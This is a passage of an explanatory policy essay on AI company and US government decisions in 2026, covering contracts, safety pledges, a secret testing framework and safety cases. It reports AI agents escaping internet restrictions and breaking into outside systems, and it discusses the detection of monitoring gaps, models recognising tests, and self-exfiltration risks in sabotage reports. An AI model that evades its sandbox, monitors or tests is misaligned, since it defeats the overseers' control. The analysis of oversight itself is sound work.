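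The assurance about the NSA is weaker than the surveillance clause. OpenAI said the department had "affirmed" it, but did not include it in the contract language it published. Poulson found that when OpenAI made its announcement, it also had an active $3.5 million contract to provide AI training to US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. That contract doesn't contradict the assurance, because Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency. But the same officer has usually led both Cyber Command and the NSA, and OpenAI's announcement did not mention the contract.

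Even with a complete contract, outsiders would not know how the military uses a model. OpenAI says it can check how its models are used because they run on cloud systems with OpenAI's own filters and its engineers have security clearances. Other companies seem to know less. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

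### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic weakened one of its best-known safety promises in the same week that it defied the Pentagon. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them. The third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would now consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and saw a serious risk of catastrophe.

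Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision to Time magazine. He thought it would help nobody if the company stopped while its competitors carried on, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. The company had also hoped its policy would encourage governments to pass similar rules, but the United States had not done so. Kaplan denied that Anthropic was giving in to commercial pressure.

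Anthropic got some outside advice from people it chose. Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read an early draft of the new policy. He told Time that the company seemed to be moving into "triage mode" because methods of measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He liked the policy's emphasis on openness, which included a promise of regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. But he worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

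Kaplan's argument has some merit, since a pause by one company may achieve little. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a company that promises to pause only when it has a comfortable lead will rarely have to give up much. The public also lost some of its influence over the company. Breaking a public promise raises C, the cost of exposure, and Anthropic avoided most of that increase by changing the promise in advance.

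Anthropic did not restore the pledge after being criticised for dropping it. Customers seem to have hardly noticed that it was gone, and within days they were downloading Claude in record numbers to reward the company for its stand against the Pentagon. A quarrel with the defence secretary is much easier to follow than a revised safety policy, though the policy may have more effect on the danger from future models.

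The revision changed a general rule in a way safety campaigners did not want, by removing Anthropic's commitment to how it would respond to the risks. Anthropic did publish more about those risks, as campaigners wanted.

### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

By summer 2026 some of the pressure on AI companies was coming from their own employees. In July a group of them published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in a post on X that spread widely. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. A day later Anthropic reported a fourth case of a Claude model reaching other organisations' computer systems during a cybersecurity test (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

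On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access from inside the company. Altman agreed the same day and promised to match the commitment. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay without making a similar promise.

The essay came soon after Coxon's resignation, and its title echoes the employees' letter. Amodei probably knew of both, but that doesn't show that either changed his mind. Repeated break-ins by his own company's models gave him another strong reason to write, and he had been warning about the dangers of AI for years. The essay was consistent with the February revision, because he wanted companies to slow down together and did not restore Anthropic's promise to stop alone.

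Altman's quick promise is easier to explain, because Amodei had just made a public commitment and Altman would have looked careless not to match it. An employee or customer who wants a safety measure may therefore do best to persuade one company first, since its rivals then have to explain why they won't follow. This doesn't always work, as the reaction of Musk and Hassabis shows.

Some members of the public tried to influence the companies' decisions against a slowdown. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating one. A company deciding whether to cooperate with its rivals on safety now also had to consider this lawsuit.

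### Decisions that followed incidents and tests

On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Hours earlier it had disclosed that its agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, had probed US government websites. It attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent got around internet restrictions during a training run. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

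Both decisions were what many critics wanted, and both came after Coxon's resignation and Altman's promise to slow down, but the timing alone does not show that the critics caused them. The promise had not led OpenAI to pause in the thirteen days before the announcement, and the pause came five days after a specific failure. The decision on Astra depended on test results that the public had not seen, so outsiders could not have cited those results in asking OpenAI to shelve the model.

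Public pressure may still have affected how OpenAI reacted. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report of 29 September that executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If that is accurate, the company did not automatically choose caution when staff raised concerns in private. A month of headlines about escaping agents would have made another incident more embarrassing, and so made a delay more attractive. Without access to OpenAI's internal discussions, it is hard to prove that the company acted in anticipation of public reaction.

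The warnings also show that staff can have little influence when they object only inside the company. OpenAI's researchers had helped change a contract within three days in March, when their criticism was public and customers were leaving. The employees who warned about testing had better information than any customer, but executives could ignore them with little immediate consequence.

### The White House accord

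On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. The companies promised to set up internal controls and oversight teams, hire external auditors, and have an independent committee review the auditors' findings. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. It is separate from the government's unpublished framework for testing models.

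Earlier that month Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", so he had at least changed his public position. The incidents and the argument about a slowdown came first and probably contributed. The companies also had their own reason to sign, since a voluntary accord is less burdensome than a law. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, and opponents of regulation could cite the accord.

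On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each would form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it would introduce controls to stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they would have minimum standards for those controls, and would "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

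The accord's milestones are more useful than the original promises because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year. But no milestone requires a company to publish what its auditor finds or to delay a model if the findings are bad, so a company could meet every date without changing any release. The accord changes a general rule on paper, and its value will depend on how independent the auditors are.

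State governments had more power to compel the companies. In early September, three weeks before the companies promised to hire auditors, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. In October OpenAI told Newsom that it supported mandatory annual audits. California's attorney general still sued the company over its testing practices on 16 November, and OpenAI called the suit unfair. A company facing lawsuits in several states has good reasons to accept audits whatever its customers think. The public therefore deserves little direct credit for that change, although voters elect the officials who bring the suits.

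### Which levers reached which decisions

Customers, staff, journalists and legislators each influenced some decisions and failed to influence others.

| Lever | Decisions it probably helped to change | Decisions it did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | The surveillance clause in OpenAI's Pentagon contract | The classified deployment; the end of Anthropic's pause pledge |
| Staff, current and former | OpenAI's exit agreements; the surveillance clause | OpenAI's testing schedule, if the New York Times report is right |
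| Press | OpenAI's exit agreements | The secrecy of the full Pentagon contract |
| Legislators and state officials | OpenAI's public support for mandatory audits | The lack of a binding federal safety law |

Customers could punish OpenAI quickly, but they responded only to a dispute they could understand. Employees knew much more and were expensive to replace. They had the most influence when they spoke publicly. Journalists turned private complaints into documents that executives had to explain. The journalists' FOIA suit was slower and produced less, partly because the government could redact what mattered.

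In both of OpenAI's quick reversals, critics combined several kinds of pressure and had an exact text to attack. Piper's sources gave her the exit papers, and OpenAI itself published the contract paragraph that left out purchased data. Critics could point to the missing words, and the company could add them over a weekend. Critics of OpenAI's model testing had no comparable paragraph to correct, and they did not learn that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed its tests until the company had already decided to withhold it.

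## The unpublished US framework for testing frontier AI models

Critics could attack OpenAI's Pentagon contract because the company had published two paragraphs of it. The government has published none of its seven-page framework for reviewing frontier models. The previous administration also kept part of its AI policy secret, but it disclosed more about who would test models and for which dangers.

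### The 2024 memorandum and its classified annex

On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI and published its main text. The AI Safety Institute was to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, within 180 days and with the companies' agreement. The NSA would run classified tests of whether models could help with hacking, and the Department of Energy would test for nuclear and radiological dangers. Anyone could therefore find out which agency was responsible for which danger, though some tests were secret.

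A companion document, also public, limited how national security agencies could use AI. For example, it banned them from tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights.

The memorandum also had a classified annex. The White House disclosed only that the annex existed and that it covered sensitive subjects such as countering adversaries' use of AI. In Pozen's terms, the annex was a shallow secret, because people could object to its existence but not to its contents.

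The American Civil Liberties Union argued that the policy left the agencies largely to police themselves. It asked for transparency, independent oversight and a way for people to seek redress when AI systems made mistakes. The administration left office three months later without publishing the annex.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift in priorities under President Trump from AI safety, in the sense of making models follow human values, to protecting computer systems from attack.

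### How a model becomes "covered"

Executive Order 14409 was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a voluntary framework for companies and a classified benchmarking process, meaning a standard set of tests of models' hacking skills. They had to consult the Commerce Department, the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.

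A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides after consulting other officials. The government has access to a covered model for 30 days, and then it goes to "other trusted partners" whom the developer and the government choose together. The order doesn't limit how long everyone else must wait after that.

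The benchmarking process covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was bad at hacking would apparently fall outside it. The order also doesn't explain what officials may do if they find a model is dangerous. It says expressly that it creates no mandatory licence, and it gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

Critics with different politics doubt that the scheme is voluntary. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says that ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend two models worldwide. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the department's decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal tests or agreed thresholds. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026)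 and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both described the result as a licensing system in practice.

The White House denied this in a statement quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, saying that it was not overseeing all new models because that would chill free speech and innovation. The order does let companies refuse a review. But any company that had seen Anthropic's models go offline had a good reason to accept one, and it couldn't check whether refusing was safe because the rules were unpublished.

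### Who saw the framework

Officials finished the framework on time. It carries the date 31 July 2026, one day before the deadline.

Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that the national cyber director's office sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the three companies jointly submitted edits. Joint edits look more like the collective advice that the Federal Advisory Committee Act covers than three separate opinions would. A court would need to know whether officials had asked for a joint answer or the companies had decided to send one themselves.

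The White House then met with selected companies on 4 August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies attended, and adds that those companies agreed to the arrangement. The framework was already four days old, so the meetings were briefings rather than consultations. Only the three companies that edited the draft had a chance to influence it.

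Smaller laboratories, developers of open models, outside testers and the public had no comparable opportunity to influence the draft. The smaller developers told Fortune they worried that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. They had a commercial interest in raising this concern, but the companies that edited the draft also had a commercial interest in what it said.

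Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people familiar with White House meetings about it. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) collects these reports. The framework apparently covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, without clearly defining either standard. While a model is under review, the company would keep it in a high-security environment, log access to it, and limit its own employees' use of it.

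If these reports are right, "national security" could cover biological weapons as well as hacking, so the framework might go further than the order's benchmarking process. Nobody can check this without the text. The framework also reportedly leaves out open models. That is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, because a company can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, as it could withdraw a closed one. There may be good legal or practical reasons for the exclusion, but the government hasn't published any.

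In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### How much of it needs to be secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. A good hacking test may use software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, or techniques that the NSA uses against other countries. Publishing the test would give these to attackers. Developers could also train their models on the published tasks, and scores would then no longer be a good measure of a model's real ability.

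Keeping the tests secret from the public doesn't entirely prevent this second problem. The order lets officials share their assessments with AI developers "as appropriate", so some of the information may reach the companies, which have the strongest motive to use it to manipulate the results.

The classified threshold is a harder case. Suppose the NSA's rule were that a model is covered if it breaks into a simulated company network in at least 40% of attempts. Publishing that rule would not help anybody break into a network, and it would let hospitals argue that 40% was far too high and developers argue that older models already passed it. Whenever the government decided that a model was not covered, foreign governments would learn that it had scored below 40%, but this seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of letting people argue about the level of risk.

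The export rules for encryption already combine secret assessment methods with a public threshold, a key length of 56 bits for common types of encryption. In October 2022, the Commerce Department similarly published limits on the computing power of advanced AI chips and on how fast they could exchange data with other chips.

The chip rules also illustrate the best argument against publishing thresholds, which is that companies can design products to stay under them. Nvidia designed the A800, a version of its A100 chip for China, with a data speed of 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600. This complied with the rule but defeated much of its purpose. In October 2023 the department removed the data-speed test and rewrote the limits. An AI developer might likewise train a model to score 39% on a test with a 40% threshold. But because the chip rule was public, outside experts could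 see the gap and argue for closing it. If the threshold were secret, only the government and perhaps the developers would know about the gap.

The government had no comparable public rule when it suspended Anthropic's models in June. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, a Biden-era rule would have added the trained parameters of some AI models to the export-control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The Commerce Department therefore used export law against a product that the public list probably didn't cover.

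There is much less reason to hide the rest of the framework. Protect Democracy wants the framework's text, the terms for taking part, the participants' names, the criteria for choosing trusted partners, and the legal authority for the scheme. It says it doesn't want the classified tests or thresholds. If the rest stays secret, an excluded company can't find out why it was excluded, and nobody can tell whether officials chose the partners on merit or as a favour to friends.

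The nonprofit also argues that keeping the framework unpublished could hinder safety research. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company and independent testers published detailed reports on what had gone wrong. Outside researchers began working on ways to prevent it but couldn't find out whether the federal review looked for the same behaviour. They might duplicate the government's work, or wrongly assume that the government was already testing for a problem it had missed.

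The government can more reasonably withhold the partners' names than anything else on this list. A power company with early access to a powerful hacking model might become a target for thieves, and AI companies don't usually publish their customer lists. The government could avoid most of this danger by publishing only the selection criteria and the number of partners. This would reveal favouritism less reliably than publishing the names, but a reviewer with security clearance could check the names against the criteria.

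The legal basis seems the hardest part to justify keeping secret. Just Security published an argument that any mandatory review would need an existing or new statute, and the order cites no statute for one. If the government has found a suitable law, citing it would not reveal how to hack a computer.

### Letters and bills

In September, more than two dozen organisations wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework, according to Semafor. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. They wrote that the government had "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters of the process". The signatories listed by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) range from Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation, to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. This range makes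 it harder to dismiss the request as simply a push for stricter or looser AI policy.

Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators wrote to officials in early October asking how much industry had influenced the framework. Officials have no duty to answer a letter from senators in the minority, and the framework remained secret.

Bills would have more force, but the proposals the Congressional Research Service listed in July had other purposes. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require developers to evaluate certain models before using them. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers transparency and security testing. Either might have produced more public information about models, but neither included a requirement to publish this framework, which did not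 yet exist. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will expire, and supporters would have to introduce them again.

Congress also had a less direct way to demand answers. Executive Order 14409 created a clearinghouse, later named Gold Eagle, through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws. It relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits for sharing such information. That protection was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a senior official had admitted that Gold Eagle would struggle without it. Legislators could have refused to renew the law until they saw the terms of the programme. Instead, the Senate voted in August for a short extension in a government funding bill. As with Section 702, the expiry date gave Congress an opportunity, but legislators also had reasons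 to keep the existing system running.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for fast processing, arguing that new models were passing through the review every few weeks and the records would soon be out of date. Protect Democracy (2026) also asked for an itemised index of anything the agencies withheld.

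The cyber director's office said it would need more than 20 days. The Treasury and the export-control bureau missed the ten-day deadline for deciding whether to expedite the request, and the science office asked for it to be resubmitted by another route. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked for a court order to release the records by the end of the month. Its supporting statements included one from Josh Becker, a California state senator. Protect Democracy argued that his legislature was about to vote on AI standards without knowing what the federal ones were.

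The science office soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported that nearly everything of interest was redacted. The pages showed that Michael Kratsios, the head of the office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had been involved, as expected. None of the agencies had released a page before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit probably sped up their response, but it did little to improve what they released.

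Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record. On 30 October the government refused to release any of them. Bot Mutiny describes the letter and index, which list 30 records totalling 60 pages.

| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
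| 28 messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners could see a model early, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused despite a September agreement between the two sides. Such agreements in FOIA cases usually commit an agency to search for records and respond by a certain date, but the agency can still claim exemptions.

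The government's use of Exemption 1, which covers classified information, is surprising because a White House official suggested in August that the framework was unclassified. When reporters asked about it, the official said that just because things were unclassified "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official may have misspoken, only part of the framework may be classified, or officials may have classified it after the request, as the rules allow. Even if only part is classified, the letter says that the government could not reasonably separate out anything to release.

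It would be odd to classify the rules of a voluntary programme when most of the laboratory staff who must follow them have no security clearance, as a critic points out in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. However, showing the framework to a few company representatives doesn't make it public, and some of them may have had clearances.

For Exemption 3, which covers information protected by another statute, the government relied on the same 2015 law that supports Gold Eagle. That law protects information that people share with the government about cyber threats and defences. It might cover a company's report of a software flaw, but it applies much less naturally to procedures that the government wrote itself.

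Exemption 5 may be the hardest to overcome. The government uses it to claim privileges for internal debate before a decision, legal advice and confidential communications with the president. The privilege for internal debate is weak for a finished framework that officials are already applying. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One* explains that courts have found the presidential privilege harder to defeat than the other two. In another case, about American strikes on boats, a judge recently rejected the claims about internal debate and legal advice but was still considering the presidential one.

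Protect Democracy can cite as precedent a 2013 case in which a federal judge ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign development, despite the government's claim of presidential privilege. Officials had distributed the directive widely as policy, so it was hard to describe as confidential advice. A framework that companies use to prepare their models for review looks quite similar. But the 2013 document was unclassified, so this argument wouldn't defeat Exemption 1.

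In the index, the first message about trusted partners is dated 25 June, around the time OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials finished the framework more than five weeks later, so they were deciding who could see unreleased models before the written rules were complete.

The government also listed the draft order as the record of legal authority for both the framework and Gold Eagle, and it listed no separate legal opinion. The Justice Department might have an opinion that wasn't listed, since Protect Democracy didn't sue that department. But if the best evidence these four agencies have is a draft that the president never signed in that form, the critics are right to ask what law the agencies are using.

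Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November, and no later ruling appears to have attracted news coverage. A judge could read the seven pages in private in less than an hour, but could take months to decide whether the government may withhold them. The refusal came 84 days after the original request, almost as long as three consecutive 30-day reviews.

### The testing centre stops publishing

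The public has lost another source of information about government testing. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as it is now called, has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In August, members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely AI systems performed.

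Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop, citing national security. This would explain the timing, but the site is not a strong source, and the White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

The centre had published some test results before. In late 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart released reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that included results on hacking tasks. In 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Today's models are far better at hacking, so officials may have good reasons to publish less detail. They could still release a short summary without describing the tasks. If they publish nothing, outsiders can't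 even tell whether the government has found a problem.

The Congressional Research Service points out that the centre's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI never required it to publish anything. Its reports depended on the goodwill of officials and companies, so officials could stop publishing them without breaking a rule.

The centre is also poorly placed to insist on publishing. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director. The government hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that political appointees could soften the findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more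 money and influence. Both could happen, and if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether either has.

Trump has put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argues that this choice reflects a wider shift toward treating model safety mainly as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

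### What had changed by December 2026

The campaign for publication had won attention, with senators, journalists and groups that rarely agree with each other all asking for the document.

Some details of the framework had become public, but not the framework itself. Unnamed sources described parts of its contents, and the lawsuit revealed its title, date and length, as well as the messages about trusted partners. Some of the sources spoke before Protect Democracy filed its request, so what they revealed cannot be credited to the lawsuit or the letters.

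There is no good evidence that any of this changed a general rule. The most important publicly known change cut the review period from 90 days to 30. It followed private lobbying by technology leaders and came before the letters and the lawsuit. The three companies' joint edits may have changed other rules, but outsiders cannot compare the drafts. The general rule on publishing the centre's tests changed in the direction campaigners opposed.

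There is also no evidence that the campaign changed a decision about a particular model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September while the lawsuit was under way, and anyone who objected to the government's review of it would have had no published standard to cite. Officials may have handled some reviews more carefully because they expected the records to come out, but the records released so far would not show this.

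### What Congress can demand from January 2027

*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and will gain subpoena power when the new Congress meets on 3 January. A subpoena is much stronger than a FOIA request. Under the act, exemptions don't authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress, so a committee can demand the framework, the 28 messages and the centre's unpublished tests.

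National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027* predicts that committees will ask about AI model testing. Maggie Hassan, the senator who requested the GAO's tests of AI platforms, is likely to chair the Senate committee on homeland security. Her staff have already advertised for an adviser on AI security and safety.

The administration can still resist by claiming executive privilege or by showing classified records only to members and staff with clearances. If officials ignore a subpoena, the House or Senate can hold them in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. A civil lawsuit to enforce the subpoena can take years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and didn't hear his testimony until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

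Committees may do better by asking the companies. National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* predicts that investigators will turn to private firms if the administration refuses, because firms have more to lose by not complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly edited the draft, so they may have kept copies. The laboratories also received the messages about trusted partners. A promise of confidentiality doesn't excuse a company from a congressional subpoena. Classification is a bigger obstacle, because a company could be breaking the law if it gave a classified document to somebody without a clearance.

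Congress could also write a duty to publish into a bill that the president needs, such as the annual defence bill or the next extension of the 2015 information-sharing law. It used a statute in this way in 2007 to make the total intelligence budget public. A requirement to publish the framework's definitions, selection criteria and legal authority, but not the tests, would be similarly limited. Trump could veto the bill, but he would lose its other provisions too.

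Even if a committee obtains the framework, the public may not see it. Its members might read it in private and agree with the administration that it should stay secret, or they might find something alarming that they can't legally describe. Senator Wyden was in that second position with the phone records programme in 2011. Legislators could still ask about the framework's unclassified parts at a public hearing, where a named official would at least have to defend them.

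## What safety cases and evaluations disclose, and who sees the rest

Members of Congress who question officials about the federal AI reviews at a public hearing will have to decide what they can discuss without helping an attacker. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some of the information in it could help an attacker, but a lot of it couldn't. AI companies already publish much of what safety cases contain, and the public depends on a few authorized reviewers to read the rest.

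### Five parts of a safety case

The benefits and drawbacks of publishing a safety case vary so much between its parts that each part is worth considering separately.

| Part | What outsiders could judge | Cost of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk accepted | Whether the benefits justify the danger | Low, though developers may aim just below a published limit |
| Argument | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence | Low to moderate, because it may describe weak safeguards |
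| Test method | Whether the test was hard and realistic enough | Low for a description, high for the tasks themselves |
| Results | How capable the model is and how certain anyone can be | Usually low |
| Dangerous or security-sensitive details | Little, except for specialists | High |

The question of how much risk is acceptable requires the least technical knowledge, yet companies tend to be vague about it. Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, might help cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes, and called it "very low but not negligible". Two readers could accept this wording while one took it to mean a chance of one in a thousand and the other a chance of one in a million. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected deaths would be 1,000 at the higher probability and one at the lower. Anthropic may have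 no reliable way to calculate the probability, but it could publish a rough range.

Outsiders can also judge much of the argument. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, summarises Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6. Anthropic listed eight ways in which a model could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. It also made four general claims, including that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR's main objection, which readers can understand without knowing any trade secrets, was that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

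But publishing an argument can expose weak safeguards. METR reported in its review that Anthropic automatically monitored about 10% of the use of Claude Code, its programming tool. If Anthropic chose sessions at random, a single harmful session would have a 90% chance of escaping monitoring, but Anthropic would have about an 88% chance of monitoring at least one of 20 such sessions (1 − 0.9²⁰). A dishonest employee might find the 10% figure useful, but it also gave METR's readers a good reason to want wider monitoring, which METR recommended.

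A description of a test is much safer to publish than its tasks. Readers who know that a test lasts 20 hours and has no human defenders can judge whether it is realistic, and a developer can't train a model to pass it from that description alone. Results are usually safe to publish too, because no one can learn how to repeat a success from the success rate. Someone could learn that from the commands, software flaws and laboratory steps behind the results, but most people would learn nothing from these about whether the risk is acceptable.

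### A simulated network attack

A report from spring 2026 shows how far this separation can go. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government's testing body, examined Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated the attack would take people about 20 hours.

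The model had ten attempts, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It completed three, and no earlier model had completed any. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

Readers can calculate more from these numbers than AISI stated. The three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps each, only slightly better than Opus 4.6. Most of the new model's lead therefore came from the three complete attempts.

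Ten attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty. By a standard calculation, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An attacker can keep trying, and if attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of success in one attempt. With five attempts, this gives about 30% if p is 7%, 83% if p is 30%, and over 99% if p is 65%. A hospital deciding how quickly to improve its defences might reasonably plan for the higher figures.

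AISI disclosed that its simulated network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. The model failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, but AISI warned that the model had got stuck on the ordinary computer systems there. Without that explanation, readers might have taken the failure as evidence that industrial equipment was safe.

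The report contained no transcripts, commands or list of the flaws the model exploited, so outsiders couldn't check whether AISI had counted the steps correctly. It also didn't give a success rate at which a developer should withhold a model. AISI advises and tests, and Anthropic decided who could use the model. The public therefore got the method and the results without learning how much risk anyone had accepted.

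A month later AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it completed the company simulation in six out of ten attempts and the industrial one in three out of ten. The rise from three to six on the company simulation is weak evidence by itself, since two models that each had a 45% chance of success per attempt would differ by at least three successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. The industrial result is more convincing, because no model had completed that simulation before. AISI published enough for readers to draw this distinction, with no obvious harm to security, which makes it harder to see why the American testing centre needs to publish nothing.

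### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Developers usually release a major new model with a system card that describes the model's tests and safeguards. In its cards, OpenAI compares the test results with the danger levels defined in its public Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers its models together and gives its overall judgement of the danger.

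Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows redactions for reasons including legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason. In Pozen's terms these are shallow secrets, because readers know that something is being withheld. For example, the table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, marks one appendix as redacted.

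In an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that was commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The test is sensible, but Anthropic applies it to its own secrets, so METR's opinion of the redactions is useful. METR read all five redacted passages in the 2026 sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It thought publishing them would harm Anthropic without helping the public much, although part of one passage could have been included with little harm. The redactions had little influence on METR's conclusions.

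A count of redactions understates what the public is missing, because much relevant information was never in the report. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. In response, Anthropic disclosed that it had used an automatic scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power, and that the scan had failed on 4% of tasks. It also said that a test of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention had problems, and that the true score was probably lower than the published one. The public learned both facts from METR's review. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included such information in the report.

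Anthropic relied heavily on a staff survey to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, but how much a reader could learn about the survey depended on the document. According to the sabotage report, none of the 16 participants thought the model could do this within three months, even with better tools. According to the fuller account in Anthropic's public system card, three participants had at first thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company contacted them.

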